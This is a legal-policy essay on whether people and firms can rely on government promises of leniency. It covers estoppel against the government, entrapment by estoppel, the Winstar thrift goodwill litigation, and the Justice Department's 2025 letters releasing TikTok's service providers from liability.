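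In *Heckler* the government had asked the Court to rule that estoppel could never apply against it. The Court declined because it did not want to rule out that citizens' interest in "some minimum standard of decency, honor, and reliability" might sometimes prevail. Several earlier opinions had left room for an exception for affirmative misconduct. The idea goes back to a 1961 case in which a consular official told a pregnant woman that she could not travel to the United States in her condition. Her child, born abroad, later claimed citizenship. The Court described the official's remark as well-meant advice that fell far short of misconduct, and it left open whether worse conduct would have changed the outcome.

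The Supreme Court has never answered this question, so lower courts have had to guess. The Federal Circuit described one attempt by the Fifth Circuit, in a case where an immigrant had applied for permanent residence just before turning 21 and officials had processed the application so slowly that he became too old to qualify. The Fifth Circuit held that ordinary negligence or delay would not be enough, but it let him try to prove that the officials had been reckless or had delayed on purpose.

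The Supreme Court said in 1990 that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed. According to *209. Estoppel*, an archived entry in the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for civil cases, no Supreme Court decision holds that estoppel applies against the government "in any circumstance".

### The Supreme Court's reversal

Seven justices voted against Richmond. Justice Kennedy, writing for six of them, again avoided a general ban on estoppel and relied on the Appropriations Clause of the Constitution, which lets money leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". Congress had set up the pension fund to pay benefits "as provided by" the pension statute. That statute denied Richmond an annuity for those six months, so Congress had appropriated no money to pay him. No court could order the payment, because "courts cannot estop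 the Constitution". Kennedy added that an official who knowingly made such a payment without a court order would commit a federal crime.

Justice Stevens agreed with the result only because he thought *Merrill* required it. He called the constitutional argument "a red herring" because, in his view, Congress appropriates money for whole programmes, and the dispute was about the rules for running this one. His objection has some force, because on Kennedy's reasoning an ordinary overpayment caused by a clerk's mistake would seem to breach the Constitution.

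Justices Marshall and Brennan dissented. Marshall would have read an exception into the pension statute, as the Court had done with other statutes when a literal reading led to unfair results. He argued that even without an exception, a court could decline to hear a constitutional argument when the government itself caused the problem, just as it normally does when a party raises such an argument too late.

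The ruling covers claims for money. Justice White, who joined Kennedy's opinion, wrote separately to stress this. He saw "a world of difference" between asking a court to make officials violate a statute, as Richmond did, and asking it to stop a prosecution that officials were free not to bring anyway. Most firms that rely on forbearance would be in the second position.

### The reasons against estoppel

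The most serious argument is again the separation of powers. If courts held the government to wrong advice, officials could cancel a limit on benefits by telling everyone that it did not apply. This would be a real danger if estoppel were easy to obtain, and it is greater when the executive deliberately declines to enforce a law, as it did with TikTok's service providers. But the Navy gave its wrong advice because it was using an old form, not because anyone there was trying to defeat the 1982 amendment.

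The argument is also hard to reconcile with the affirmative misconduct exception. Fairness favours estoppel most strongly when an official lies deliberately, because that treats the citizen worse than an honest mistake does. But a deliberate misstatement is also the most effective way for an executive to get round Congress. Worse misconduct therefore strengthens the arguments both for and against estoppel, which may be partly why the Court has never settled the exception's limits.

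The need to protect public money explains *Richmond* and, to a lesser extent, *Merrill* and *Heckler*, but not the immigration cases, in which the Court rejected the claims of people who wanted residence or citizenship. Kennedy feared "endless litigation" and an unpredictable drain on the Treasury. Marshall replied that lower courts had been considering such claims for almost 30 years with no noticeable effect on public funds. Neither justice gave figures, though the government would have had an obvious reason to provide them if the cost had been large.

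Kennedy also worried that officials would stop giving advice if their mistakes could bind the government, and that this would most hurt people who could not afford a lawyer. The CFTC made a similar prediction about no-action letters in the PredictIt case. The prediction is plausible, but wrong advice also hurts these people most, because they have no way of catching the mistake. OPM could have replaced an outdated form much more easily than every disabled federal retiree could have checked the statute. In 1989 Congress gave relief to people who missed out on Social Security benefits because staff had misinformed them, so it evidently did not expect those staff to stop giving advice.

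Kennedy's answer to cases of hardship was that people could ask Congress for help. It does sometimes pass laws for named individuals or small groups, including one in 1988 for members of the armed forces who had joined the wrong retirement plan on bad advice. But few people can get an Act of Congress passed over $3,993. The arguments against estoppel do justify some caution about letting a clerk's error create a right to public money. They are much weaker as reasons for punishing someone who did what an official said was legal, and in criminal cases the Supreme Court has protected such people. (European courts go further and protect some "legitimate expectations" outside criminal law too.)

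### Entrapment by estoppel

A criminal defendant can argue that an official said the conduct was legal. This defence, called entrapment by estoppel, rests on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which requires the government to treat people fairly before it punishes them.

The defence began with *Raley v. State of Ohio* (1959). A state commission investigating "un-American" activities questioned four people and led them to believe that they could refuse to give answers that might incriminate them. But an Ohio statute gave witnesses immunity and so took away that right. The state prosecuted all four for refusing to answer, and its highest court upheld the convictions, reasoning that they should have known the law. The Supreme Court called this "an indefensible sort of entrapment" and reversed the convictions, except for one on which the justices split evenly.

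*Cox v. Louisiana* (1965) involved a state law that banned demonstrations "near" a courthouse. The police chief told the protest's leader that his chosen site did not count as near, but officials later took the opposite view (Aichinger, 2009, *Cox v. Louisiana (1965)*). The U.S. Supreme Court followed *Raley* and reversed the leader's conviction.

A business used the same argument in *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp* (1973), usually called PICCO. An 1899 statute prohibited dumping refuse in navigable rivers without a permit. For years the Army Corps of Engineers, which administered the law, had published regulations treating it as a ban only on waste that obstructed ships. The company discharged industrial waste that obstructed nothing, and a jury convicted it on four counts. It was fined the maximum of $2,500 on each. The Supreme Court held that the statute covered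 the waste but that the trial judge should have let the company try to prove that the Corps had misled it.

The Court left the trial judge to decide whether the company had relied on the regulations and whether that reliance was reasonable. It may not have been, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1966 that the statute covered pollution of every kind. Justices Blackmun and Rehnquist thought that ruling so clear that nobody could reasonably have trusted the Corps afterwards.

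The justices have since disagreed about what PICCO means. In a footnote to *Heckler*, the majority cited it as a sign that the government sometimes may not enforce the law against people it has misled. Rehnquist objected that PICCO was about fair warning in criminal cases, not ordinary estoppel. The Justice Department's manual in effect adopts Rehnquist's reading.

Lower courts apply different versions of the test. According to *Entrapment by Estoppel* (2010), an article for defence lawyers, the Sixth Circuit asks whether a federal agent announced that the act was legal, whether the defendant relied on this, whether the reliance was reasonable, and whether a conviction would be unfair. The Ninth Circuit puts more weight on whether the official had real authority, and it also requires a clear statement. The Ninth Circuit's *5.4 Entrapment by Estoppel Defense*, a guide to instructing juries,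 describes a case in which an official told a marijuana seller that the matter "was up to the cities and counties", which the judges found too vague to count as permission.

Defendants still raise the defence of entrapment by estoppel and lose. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit (2026) upheld the conviction of Jacques Polzin under a federal conflict-of-interest law. Polzin argued that no reasonable jury could have rejected his defence, but the three judges unanimously disagreed in a decision that sets no precedent.

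A typical no-action letter would not meet these tests, because staff do not say in it that the conduct is legal. A defendant would have a much stronger argument if staff also concluded in the letter that the plan complies with the law.

### Fair notice and reliance statutes

Most regulatory disputes are civil, so firms often need a defence that applies outside criminal law. They may be able to use the fair-notice doctrine, which bars an agency from penalizing people for breaking a rule whose meaning they could not reasonably have known. In 1995 a federal appeals court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of its own rules on toxic chemicals but threw out a fine against General Electric, because the company could not have predicted that reading. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside findings of indecency against two television networks because the regulator had tightened its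 policy after the broadcasts.

Some agencies avoid the problem by protecting people who relied on their earlier position. The Customs Service exempted certain fuel mixtures from an import duty on ethanol, then decided that the duty applied. It let importers who had relied on the exemption finish bringing in their goods duty-free. Domestic producers objected, but the Federal Circuit upheld the arrangement.

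A fair notice argument could help a firm that holds a no-action letter, especially against penalties for conduct before staff withdrew the letter. However, the argument works only if the underlying rule is unclear. If the rule plainly prohibits the conduct, the rule itself gave the firm notice, and the firm was relying on leniency.

Congress can also protect reliance by statute. Kennedy's opinion in *Richmond* mentions several examples, including section 19(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 and section 10 of the Portal-to-Portal Act of 1947. Section 19(a) shields people from liability under the Securities Act for anything they did in good faith in conformity with an SEC rule or regulation, even if the SEC later repeals it or a court strikes it down. It does not protect reliance on a staff letter, because a staff letter is not an SEC rule or regulation.

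Section 10 protects employers against claims for unpaid minimum wages and overtime. The employer must prove that it relied in good faith on a written ruling or interpretation from the head of the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division, or on that office's enforcement policy towards employers of its kind. A letter signed by a subordinate therefore cannot qualify.

| Protection | Statements that count | What it can prevent | Does a staff no-action letter qualify? |
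|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary estoppel | A misstatement by an authorized official, with affirmative misconduct | Possibly enforcement, but never a refusal to pay money that a statute denies | Almost certainly not |
| Entrapment by estoppel | A clear official statement that the conduct is legal | A criminal conviction | Only if staff also say that the conduct is legal |
| Fair notice | The agency's rules and published positions | Penalties for past conduct | It may help if the underlying rule is unclear |
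| Section 19(a), Securities Act | SEC rules and regulations | Liability under that Act | No |
| Section 10, Portal-to-Portal Act | Written rulings and enforcement policies of the head of the Wage and Hour Division | Liability for unpaid minimum wages and overtime | Only if the head of the division issues it |

Section 10 unusually refers to enforcement policy, so an employer can sometimes defend itself by showing that the government had chosen not to enforce the law against employers like it. The defence works against both the government and the employer's own workers, who may lose wages the law would otherwise have given them.

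## Forbearance promised by contract in United States v. Winstar

Statutes that protect reliance are rare, but a regulator can also promise forbearance in a signed contract. American regulators did this in the 1980s to persuade investors to rescue failing savings institutions. Congress ended the favourable treatment in 1989, and in 1996 the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. The resulting lawsuits lasted until 2015.

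### Paying for rescues with goodwill

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent most of the money as long-term home mortgages. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old fixed-rate loans earned, and about 435 of them failed between 1981 and 1983. The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC) insured the deposits but could not afford to close every insolvent thrift. In 1985 its parent agency, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, estimated that closing them all would cost $15.8 billion, but FSLIC had only $4.55 billion, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corporation* (1996).

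The Bank Board therefore encouraged healthy thrifts and outside investors to take over the failing ones, and used an accounting rule to make this attractive. A buyer who pays $100 million for a business with $80 million of identifiable net assets can record the other $20 million as goodwill, an intangible asset that reflects such things as loyal customers. The buyer of a failed thrift took on debts larger than its assets. Regulators let the buyer record that gap as an asset too, called supervisory goodwill, and count it towards the capital (assets minus liabilities) that a thrift was required to hold as a cushion against losses.

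Suppose thrifts must have capital of at least 3% of their assets, the level the Bank Board set in January 1982. A healthy thrift takes over one that has loans worth $400 million but deposits of $460 million.

| $ million | Healthy thrift | Failing thrift | Merged, with goodwill | Merged, without goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans and other real assets | 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Supervisory goodwill | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
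| Deposits | 950 | 460 | 1,410 | 1,410 |
| Capital | 50 | −60 | 50 | −10 |
| Capital as a share of assets | 5% | −15% | 3.4% | −0.7% |

With the goodwill, the merged thrift meets the rule. Without it, the thrift is insolvent.

Goodwill also made the buyer look more profitable in the early years. The buyer had to write goodwill down as an expense, but regulators allowed up to 40 years for this. The failed thrift's loans were worth less than their face value mainly because they paid low interest. As borrowers repaid them in full, the buyer recorded the difference as a gain, typically over about seven years. If the loans in the example have a face value of $460 million, the gain is about $8.6 million a year for seven years, while the goodwill expense is $1.5 million a year for 40. Reported profit is therefore about $7.1 million a year higher for the first seven years and $1.5 million a year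 lower for the next 33, so the total effect is zero.

Between 1980 and 1986, regulators arranged more than 300 of these mergers and liquidated only 48 thrifts. FSLIC's director said that mergers had historically cost about 70% as much as liquidation, but government auditors suspected that FSLIC was underestimating their cost.

### Three rescues and the 1989 law

Glendale Federal was profitable and had a net worth of $277 million in 1981, when it took over a Florida thrift whose debts exceeded its assets by $734 million. Without the goodwill, the merger would have made Glendale insolvent by about $460 million. Investors formed Winstar to buy a small Minnesota thrift, using $2.8 million of their own money and $5.6 million from FSLIC. The Statesman Group wanted just one subsidiary of an insolvent Florida thrift, but FSLIC would help only if Statesman took over the whole thrift and three shaky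 ones in Iowa. Statesman contributed $21 million. FSLIC contributed $60 million and let Statesman permanently count $26 million of it as capital, in addition to the goodwill.

By 1988 FSLIC was insolvent by more than $50 billion. The next year Congress abolished it through the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act (FIRREA). The Act required thrifts to hold core capital of at least 3% of their assets and excluded goodwill from the calculation, apart from a partial allowance that ended by 1995. Regulators then seized and liquidated the Winstar and Statesman thrifts for failing to meet the new requirements. Glendale survived by raising a large amount of private capital. All three companies sued.

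The government replied that it had never promised to keep the old treatment. Many of the terms were in Bank Board resolutions and "forbearance letters", which the government described as statements of the policy at the time. But each company's signed agreement had a clause making those documents part of the deal. Justice Souter, who wrote the leading opinion, also thought it would have been irrational for Glendale to stake its existence on a policy that regulators could change the next day.

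### The government's defences

Seven of the nine justices held the government liable, but no opinion had majority support. Souter wrote for a plurality of four.

The government relied first on the unmistakability doctrine, under which courts do not read a contract as surrendering a sovereign power, such as the power to tax or regulate, unless it does so in unmistakable terms. Souter answered that the thrifts' contracts surrendered no such power. Congress remained free to change the capital rules, but the government had accepted the risk of a change and had to pay for the resulting losses. Souter borrowed an example from Oliver Wendell Holmes, an earlier justice, in which a person promises that it will rain tomorrow. That person cannot control the weather but can still agree to pay if it stays dry.

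The plurality would still apply the doctrine where paying damages would have the same effect as blocking the law. If a city promises a company a tax exemption and later taxes it, damages equal to the tax would restore the exemption. Paying damages to Glendale would not exempt it from FIRREA, because Glendale would still need real capital to comply.

Under the reserved powers doctrine, a government cannot contract away certain powers, however clear the contract is. Mississippi, for example, granted a company a charter to run lotteries and outlawed them a year later. In 1880 the Supreme Court held that the charter gave the company no protection. Souter again replied that a promise to pay for a change in the law does not prevent the change. He also found that FSLIC had authority to make such a promise, since Congress had empowered it in 1978 to guarantee thrifts that rescued others "against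 loss".

The government's last defence was the sovereign acts doctrine, which protects it from contract claims when one of its "public and general" acts happens to interfere with a contract. In a 1925 case, a man bought silk from the government, and a federal embargo on rail shipments of silk delayed delivery until the price had fallen. The Court refused him damages. Souter thought FIRREA was different because it had the substantial effect of releasing the government from its own contracts, as members of Congress had pointed out in debate. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, but all four in the plurality rejected the defence for another reason. The parties could not have assumed that capital rules would stay the same, since the rules had changed three times in 1982 alone.

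Justice Scalia, joined by Justices Kennedy and Thomas, thought that the unmistakability doctrine applied but that the promises were clear enough to satisfy it. He reasoned that otherwise the government would have promised to regulate in a certain way only for as long as it chose to, which would not have bound it to anything. Scalia added that people who must turn square corners when dealing with the government need not "turn them twice", meaning that they did not need a second promise that the government would keep the first.

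Chief Justice Rehnquist dissented, and Justice Ginsburg joined most of his opinion. He objected that Souter's distinction between promising not to change the law and promising to pay for a change was new, and that lawyers could use it to avoid the unmistakability doctrine simply by claiming that the government had implicitly agreed to pay. He also viewed FIRREA, a 372-page reform of the whole industry, as a general law. Souter answered that this reasoning would let Congress hide any broken promise in a long enough statute.

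Rehnquist had a point about the wording, since none of the agreements expressly stated that the government would pay if the law changed, and Souter conceded that both sides could have been clearer. But Rehnquist's suggestion that even short-term leniency was valuable because it could stave off foreclosure does not explain why Glendale agreed to the rescue. Glendale was healthy before the merger and needed leniency only because of it.

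Five justices, Scalia's group and the dissenters, thought that the unmistakability doctrine applied. A company negotiating a similar contract would therefore be wise to have the government's duty to pay written into it, and to check for terms that rule out payment. In 1991 an appeals court ruled against another thrift because its agreement expressly let the government change the capital requirements without compensation.

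### $30 billion claimed and $2.3 billion appropriated

The Supreme Court left the amount of damages to the trial court. According to the Justice Department, thrifts and their investors brought 122 cases seeking $30 billion, and 12 of the cases remained in early 2010. The last active case ended in December 2015, more than 26 years after FIRREA, with a payment of $513.6 million. The FDIC took over FSLIC's remaining obligations, and the *Financial Section* of its 2015 annual report puts the total appropriated for these cases at $2.3 billion, about 8% of what the plaintiffs had sought. The FDIC's *Executive Management Report* for 2002 projected charges of $86.1 million for defending the cases in the following fiscal year alone.

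Much of the delay came from disputes over who could sue and when. The Federalist Society's *New Chapter Opens in Goodwill Litigation* describes how the government tried to have more than 20 cases dismissed under a six-year limitation period. The government argued that the period began when FIRREA became law, while the thrifts argued that the breach came only when regulators applied the new rules. The government also argued that regulators had not arranged some of the mergers, or that the thrifts had broken their contracts first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Savings and Loan Goodwill Cases on Remand*. In Statesman's case, the court had to consider whether the owners could collect damages directly or only through the failed bank's estate, as the Federalist Society's *Recent Developments in Goodwill Litigation* explains.

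Even a thrift that had clearly lost its promised treatment found it hard to prove how much this had cost. In the example above, the merged thrift would need about $54 million of new capital to meet the 3% rule without goodwill. The thrift keeps that money and can invest it, so its loss is only the difference between the return the new investors require and what the thrift earns on their money. If they require 12% a year and the thrift earns 8%, the loss is about $2 million a year. A thrift that had cut back its lending instead had to show what loans it would have made and what profit they would have earned. If regulators had seized the thrift, its owners had to show that it would otherwise have survived.

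Citron argued in *The Continuing Cost of the S&L Crisis* that the thrifts had no basis for the huge damages they sought. Citron had worked on the government's trial team, but the results gave this view some support. Glendale won $381 million and California Federal, which had claimed lost profits, won $23 million. Several other plaintiffs won nothing.

### What the contracts added

The forbearance letters in these cases might have had little more force than an SEC no-action letter if the signed agreements had not incorporated them. FSLIC had statutory power to make contracts, whereas SEC staff cannot bind even their own commissioners. The thrifts also gave the government something in return (consideration) by taking on debts that FSLIC would otherwise have had to cover. The Court read the agreements as making the government bear the risk of a change in the law, which a no-action letter usually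 leaves with the recipient. AI companies that sign agreements with a state regulator, as some have in Utah, need to know whether they are getting a contract like these or something closer to a no-action letter.

The Tucker Act also let the thrifts seek damages for breach of a federal contract in the Court of Federal Claims, so they did not need the estoppel argument that had failed for Richmond. The Justice Department's *Appropriate Source for Payment of Judgments and Settlements* (1998) concluded that the fund holding FSLIC's old obligations should pay. Congress later appropriated to that fund whatever sums the judgments and settlements required.

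Compensation makes relying on a promise much safer, but delay weakens that protection. Without compensation, the firm that stood to gain $5 million or lose $40 million could rely on the promise only if the chance of reversal was below 1 in 9. If a contract guaranteed prompt repayment of the full $40 million, the firm could accept any chance of reversal. If the same payment came 15 years later without interest, it would be worth about $19 million at the time of the loss, using a discount rate of 5% a year, and the firm could accept a chance of reversal of up to about 19%.

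### Whether damages tie a later legislature's hands

If changing a rule means paying everyone who relied on it, a later Congress may keep a bad rule because it cannot afford to repeal it. The officials who made the promise may have spent nothing from their own budgets. The plurality admitted that damages could deter needed regulation by raising its cost, but noted that Congress had accepted this cost when it authorized FSLIC to give guarantees. It also warned that if the government could easily escape its contracts, companies would charge more to contract with it. Justice Breyer, who joined the plurality and also wrote separately, added that the government's argument had no logical stopping point. Repaying any public debt leaves a later legislature with less to spend, but that does not entitle it to default.

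Damages also address the problem Kydland and Prescott identified, because they force a later policymaker to take account of people who acted on an earlier promise. Forcing this is useful only if the promise was worth making. Supervisory goodwill let thrifts with little or no real capital keep lending at the insurer's risk, and Congress had good reason to end it.

The prospect of damages did not stop Congress from breaking the government's agreements. It passed FIRREA even though several members warned that the law would do so. Congress may have expected to avoid paying, since the government later contested its liability all the way to the Supreme Court. The $2.3 billion was also small compared with the cost of the whole crisis, which one estimate put at $140 billion by 1995. Congress might have left the rule alone if it had faced a larger bill and been certain that it would have to pay.

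## The Justice Department's letters to TikTok's service providers

The thrifts in *Winstar* had contracts, so they could sue for damages when the government broke its promises. In early 2025 the US Justice Department tried to give a group of technology companies lasting protection by letter. It told them they were not breaking a law against providing services to the video app TikTok, and told some of them it was "irrevocably" giving up its claims. The law was still in force, and the penalties could in theory reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

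### From the 2024 law to the letters

Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in 2024, by 360 votes to 58 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate. Its supporters feared that China could use TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to collect Americans' data and influence what they watched. The Act prohibits American app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless ByteDance gives up control of the app's US operations. The deadline was 19 January 2025, which the president could extend once, by 90 days, after certifying to Congress that a legally binding sale was under way.

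ByteDance argued that the Act violated free speech. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Act in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before the deadline. Apple and Google then removed TikTok from their app stores, and Oracle and Akamai, which supplied its servers and network, cut it off. Donald Trump, who was to take office the next day, urged the companies to restore service and promised to protect them. Oracle and Akamai restored service that evening, but Apple and Google waited.

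On 20 January, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the Act for 75 days. He also told the attorney general to write to each provider saying it had not violated the Act. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor now on leave at Anthropic, has been the policy's most persistent critic. In *Trump's TikTok Executive Order and the Limits of Executive Non-Enforcement*, Rozenshtein (2025) suggests that Trump may have avoided the 90-day extension because no sale was under way and the certification it required would have been false. Rozenshtein thinks even a false certification would probably have protected the companies better than the order did.

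The first letters, dated 30 January, told the companies that they had committed no violation and "incurred no liability". Apple wrote back on 8 February and Google on 10 February. Attorney General Pam Bondi answered both on 11 February, and this time the Justice Department (2025) added that it was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims the United States might have had" against them. By 13 February both companies had restored TikTok to their stores. The companies' messages are not among the published documents, but the timing suggests they had asked for a stronger assurance.

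### Which companies got a release

The department published its letters in July 2025 in response to a freedom of information request. *Justice Department Releases Letters Concerning PAFACAA Enforcement* (Rozenshtein, 2025) lists the ten companies that received them. The department told all ten that they had incurred no liability for conduct up to 19 June 2025, but it released its claims against only some of them.

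| Company | Last day covered by a release of claims in the published letters |
|---|---|
| Apple, Google | 19 June 2025 |
| Microsoft, Amazon, T-Mobile | 5 April 2025 |
| Digital Realty | None (its letter releases claims against "Amazon") |
| Oracle, Akamai, Fastly, LG | None |

Digital Realty's letter looks like a copying mistake. Microsoft's dates are also debatable. The department sent it a letter without a release on 5 April and one with a release on 8 April, and the second can be read as covering the later period too. Oracle and Akamai, which had taken the greatest risk by restoring service first, received no release in the published letters. The last published letter dates from April 2025, so the department may have sent others since. Trump kept delaying enforcement until January 2026, granting five extensions, according to OPB's *President Trump, Pam Bondi sued over sale of TikTok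 assets* (2026).

### Up to $850 billion in penalties, for five years

The Act sets a penalty of $5,000 for each user. TikTok had about 170 million American users in early 2025, so the maximum was

$$\$5{,}000 \times 170{,}000{,}000 = \$850 \text{ billion}.$$

By January 2026 TikTok claimed more than 200 million users, according to KHVH's *TikTok Finalizes Deal To Continue US Operations* (2026). That many users would raise the total potential penalty above $1 trillion. A hosting company could be penalized for everyone who uses the app, but an app store only for people who download or update it there. A store that supplied 20 million people would face up to $100 billion.

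It seems very unlikely that any government would collect such sums, but a company still has to estimate the risk. If it expects a 1% chance of a suit and a settlement at 1% of the $850 billion maximum, the expected cost is $85 million, which a large company might accept to keep an important customer. If it expects a 10% chance of a suit and a settlement at 5% of the maximum, the expected cost is $4.25 billion. Nobody has good evidence about which pair of estimates is closer to the truth.

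The government has five years to bring a case, according to Rozenshtein. It could therefore sue until January 2030 over service provided on 19 January 2025, and until January 2031 over service provided in January 2026. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so the next administration will have about one year to pursue the earliest conduct and two years to pursue the latest.

A presidential term lasts four years, so a five-year period always outlasts the term in which the president makes the promise. If Trump had given the same assurance in the last month of his term, the companies would have depended on his successor for a full term and on the president after that for most of a year.

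Limitation periods give even less protection when a violation continues. Price notes that the general period for federal crimes is also five years, but that for an ongoing offence such as a conspiracy it starts only when the offence ends. Deportation has no limitation period.

### How the companies judged the risk

Akamai was unusually frank with its investors, warning in its annual report, filed in February 2025, that "there is no assurance that we will not be exposed to liability" if the political situation changed, according to *The TikTok ban that wasn't* (Rozenshtein, 2025). Oracle told its investors that Trump's orders "prohibit the imposition of penalties at any time" for services provided during the period they covered. Executive Functions' *Corporate Responsibility and Non-Enforcement of the TikTok Ban* objects that the orders have no such legal effect. When a shareholder asked Google's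 parent company for the relevant board papers, the company's lawyers refused to hand them over without a court order.

Executive Functions suggests that the companies were probably betting that the current administration would not sue them and that a later one would have higher priorities than fighting the technology industry over a popular app. The companies may also have feared retaliation if they turned down the president's offer.

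A revocable promise also gives the president leverage. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The TikTok Ban Withers Away*, points out that Trump could threaten to resume enforcement whenever he wanted something else from these companies. The longer they relied on the promise, the more they would lose if he withdrew it. A president might therefore prefer a promise that does not bind him, which gives companies another reason to insist on a release.

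### The sale and the remaining liability

On 22 January 2026 ByteDance transferred TikTok's US business to a new joint venture. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX together own 45% of the venture, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance kept 19.9%, and its global TikTok business still runs e-commerce, advertising and marketing on the American app. ABC 17 News reported that Trump had designated the deal a "qualified divestiture", the kind of sale that satisfies the Act.

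If that designation is valid, the providers stopped violating the Act in January 2026, though the sale did not cancel any penalties for the previous year. If it is invalid, their liability may still be growing. The administration thinks ByteDance has given up enough. In July 2026 the Justice Department concluded that a separate ban on TikTok on government devices no longer applied, because ByteDance had no controlling stake. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) ridicules this reading, since ByteDance still owns part of the company and users never had to switch to a new app. A later attorney general could also reject the department's reading.

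### Why courts rarely order enforcement

As long as the executive is unwilling to enforce the Act, it will be very hard for anyone else to make it do so. The main precedent is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection had asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs it had never approved for executions. The FDA refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such refusals. It reasoned that judges are badly placed to weigh an agency's chances of success, budget and other priorities, and that an agency that does nothing is not using its power to coerce anyone.

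The presumption does not hold if Congress has told the agency when it must act. The Court also left open what happens if an agency adopts a policy so extreme that it amounts to abandoning its duties. A president who openly declines to apply a statute to the company named in it seems close to doing that.

Even then, someone needs standing, meaning an injury that gives them a right to sue. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), two states challenged federal guidelines that told immigration officers to prioritize arresting groups such as suspected terrorists and recent border crossers. The states argued that the law required more arrests and that they bore the cost of the shortfall. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that they had no standing, because a person ordinarily has no legal interest in whether the government prosecutes someone else. Here too, the Court did not decide what would happen if the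 government abandoned enforcement completely.

A pending case will test these limits. In March 2026 two software engineers who owned shares in TikTok's competitors asked the federal appeals court in Washington to declare the extensions and the sale unlawful. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, they also want the court to order the attorney general to investigate violations, because they say the Act requires him to do so. They are trying to fit within *Chaney*'s exception for duties imposed by Congress.

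The government replied that the challengers had missed a 90-day deadline and that shareholders cannot sue over harm to a company they have invested in. A former ByteDance employee has since joined the case, saying he lost his job because of the sale. In July 2026 the court left the government's motion to dismiss to the judges who will hear the whole case. By mid-November it had not ruled.

*Chaney* and *Texas* protect the providers only from outsiders who want the government to enforce the law against them. They would not help a provider if the government decided to sue it.

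### Priorities, suspensions and releases

Three kinds of leniency are easy to confuse. An agency that sets enforcement priorities decides which violations to pursue first, and other violators remain at some risk. An executive that suspends a statute tells people in advance that they may disregard it. A government that releases a claim gives up its right to sue over something that has already happened, as it does when it settles a case.

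English kings claimed a power to suspend statutes or to excuse particular people from them. Price argues that the US Constitution rejects this power by requiring the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". In an early example, a man named Smith was tried in 1806 for preparing a private military expedition against a country at peace with the United States. Smith offered evidence that the executive had known of the expedition and approved it. Justice Paterson ruled the evidence irrelevant because the president could drop the charges or pardon the crime but could not authorize anyone to commit it. Price summarizes the rule as allowing officials to ignore completed violations but not to excuse future ones.

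This distinction exposes a weakness in the February letters to Apple and Google. Bondi wrote them on 11 February but released claims for conduct up to 5 April, 53 days later. The release was ordinary for the days already past, though Apple and Google had little to be released from because they had kept TikTok out of their stores on those days. It also gave them permission to break the law from then until 5 April.

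The letters of 5 April were more useful because the department released claims over the roughly 51 days that the two companies had already been offering TikTok, as well as the next 75. If a court upholds any part of the releases, it will most likely be the part covering conduct before each letter.

### The department's argument and the replies

The department defended its position in only a few sentences, but one can build a stronger case from them. Congress gave the attorney general sole authority to enforce the Act, and the attorney general also controls the government's litigation, including settlements. Every settlement limits what later attorneys general can do, and nobody would settle with the government if a new administration could reopen the case. On this view, the letters are settlements made before anyone had filed a suit.

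The foreign-affairs argument is that Congress wanted a sale, not a shutdown, and a sale needed China's approval. The president was negotiating with China over this and over trade, and an abrupt shutdown could have wrecked the talks. The Supreme Court has accepted that Congress cannot override some of the president's powers over foreign affairs. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), it struck down a passport law because it contradicted the president's policy on the status of Jerusalem. Bondi therefore concluded that the Act "is properly read not to infringe upon" the president's core powers. A sale eventually took place, which counts against Rozenshtein's prediction in February 2025 that one was "highly unlikely" because Trump had removed ByteDance's reason to sell.

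Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, replies that the Court expressly limited *Zivotofsky* to the power to recognize foreign states and their borders. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and a law about a Chinese-owned app is a clear use of that power. Courts sometimes read a statute narrowly to avoid a constitutional conflict, but only if its wording is ambiguous. Congress foresaw that negotiations might run late and allowed a 90-day extension, so a court could not plausibly find an unlimited one in the same text. Executive Functions adds that serious defences of the policy's legality are hard to find.

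These replies seem to refute the foreign-affairs argument. If the argument were right, a president could set aside almost any sanction or trade restriction by declaring it inconvenient. The delay may have helped to produce a sale, which counts in favour of the policy but does not show that the president had the power to adopt it.

The settlement argument is better, at least for past conduct. Rozenshtein thinks a later administration would probably not be bound, but does not explain at length why the attorney general's usual power to settle would fail here. The letters do look different from normal settlements. They mention no dispute, and the companies did not pay or promise anything in return, whereas the thrifts in *Winstar* had taken on other institutions' debts. A company that wanted a stronger release could have asked for a signed agreement that covered only its past conduct and required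 something of it in return.

### When reliance deserves protection

If the releases fail, the providers will have to argue that it would be unfair to punish them for relying on the letters. Price offers the fullest account of when such an argument should succeed. He weighs fairness against the separation of powers, which usually wins, partly because one president could otherwise give away a successor's power to enforce the law. Price compares this to one Congress trying to bind the next. Price would still protect reliance in four situations:

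1. Officials told a particular party that its planned conduct was lawful. Courts already recognize this in criminal cases as entrapment by estoppel, and Price would extend it to civil and administrative penalties.
2. The reliance was indirect. For example, someone gave the government information because officials promised not to use it, or broke a secondary rule that exists only to support a ban the government was not enforcing.
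3. Congress itself blocked enforcement.
4. An open policy of non-enforcement lasted so long that people came to regard the conduct as legal. Price suggests 15 years, while admitting that the number is arbitrary, and would still allow enforcement against future conduct after a warning.

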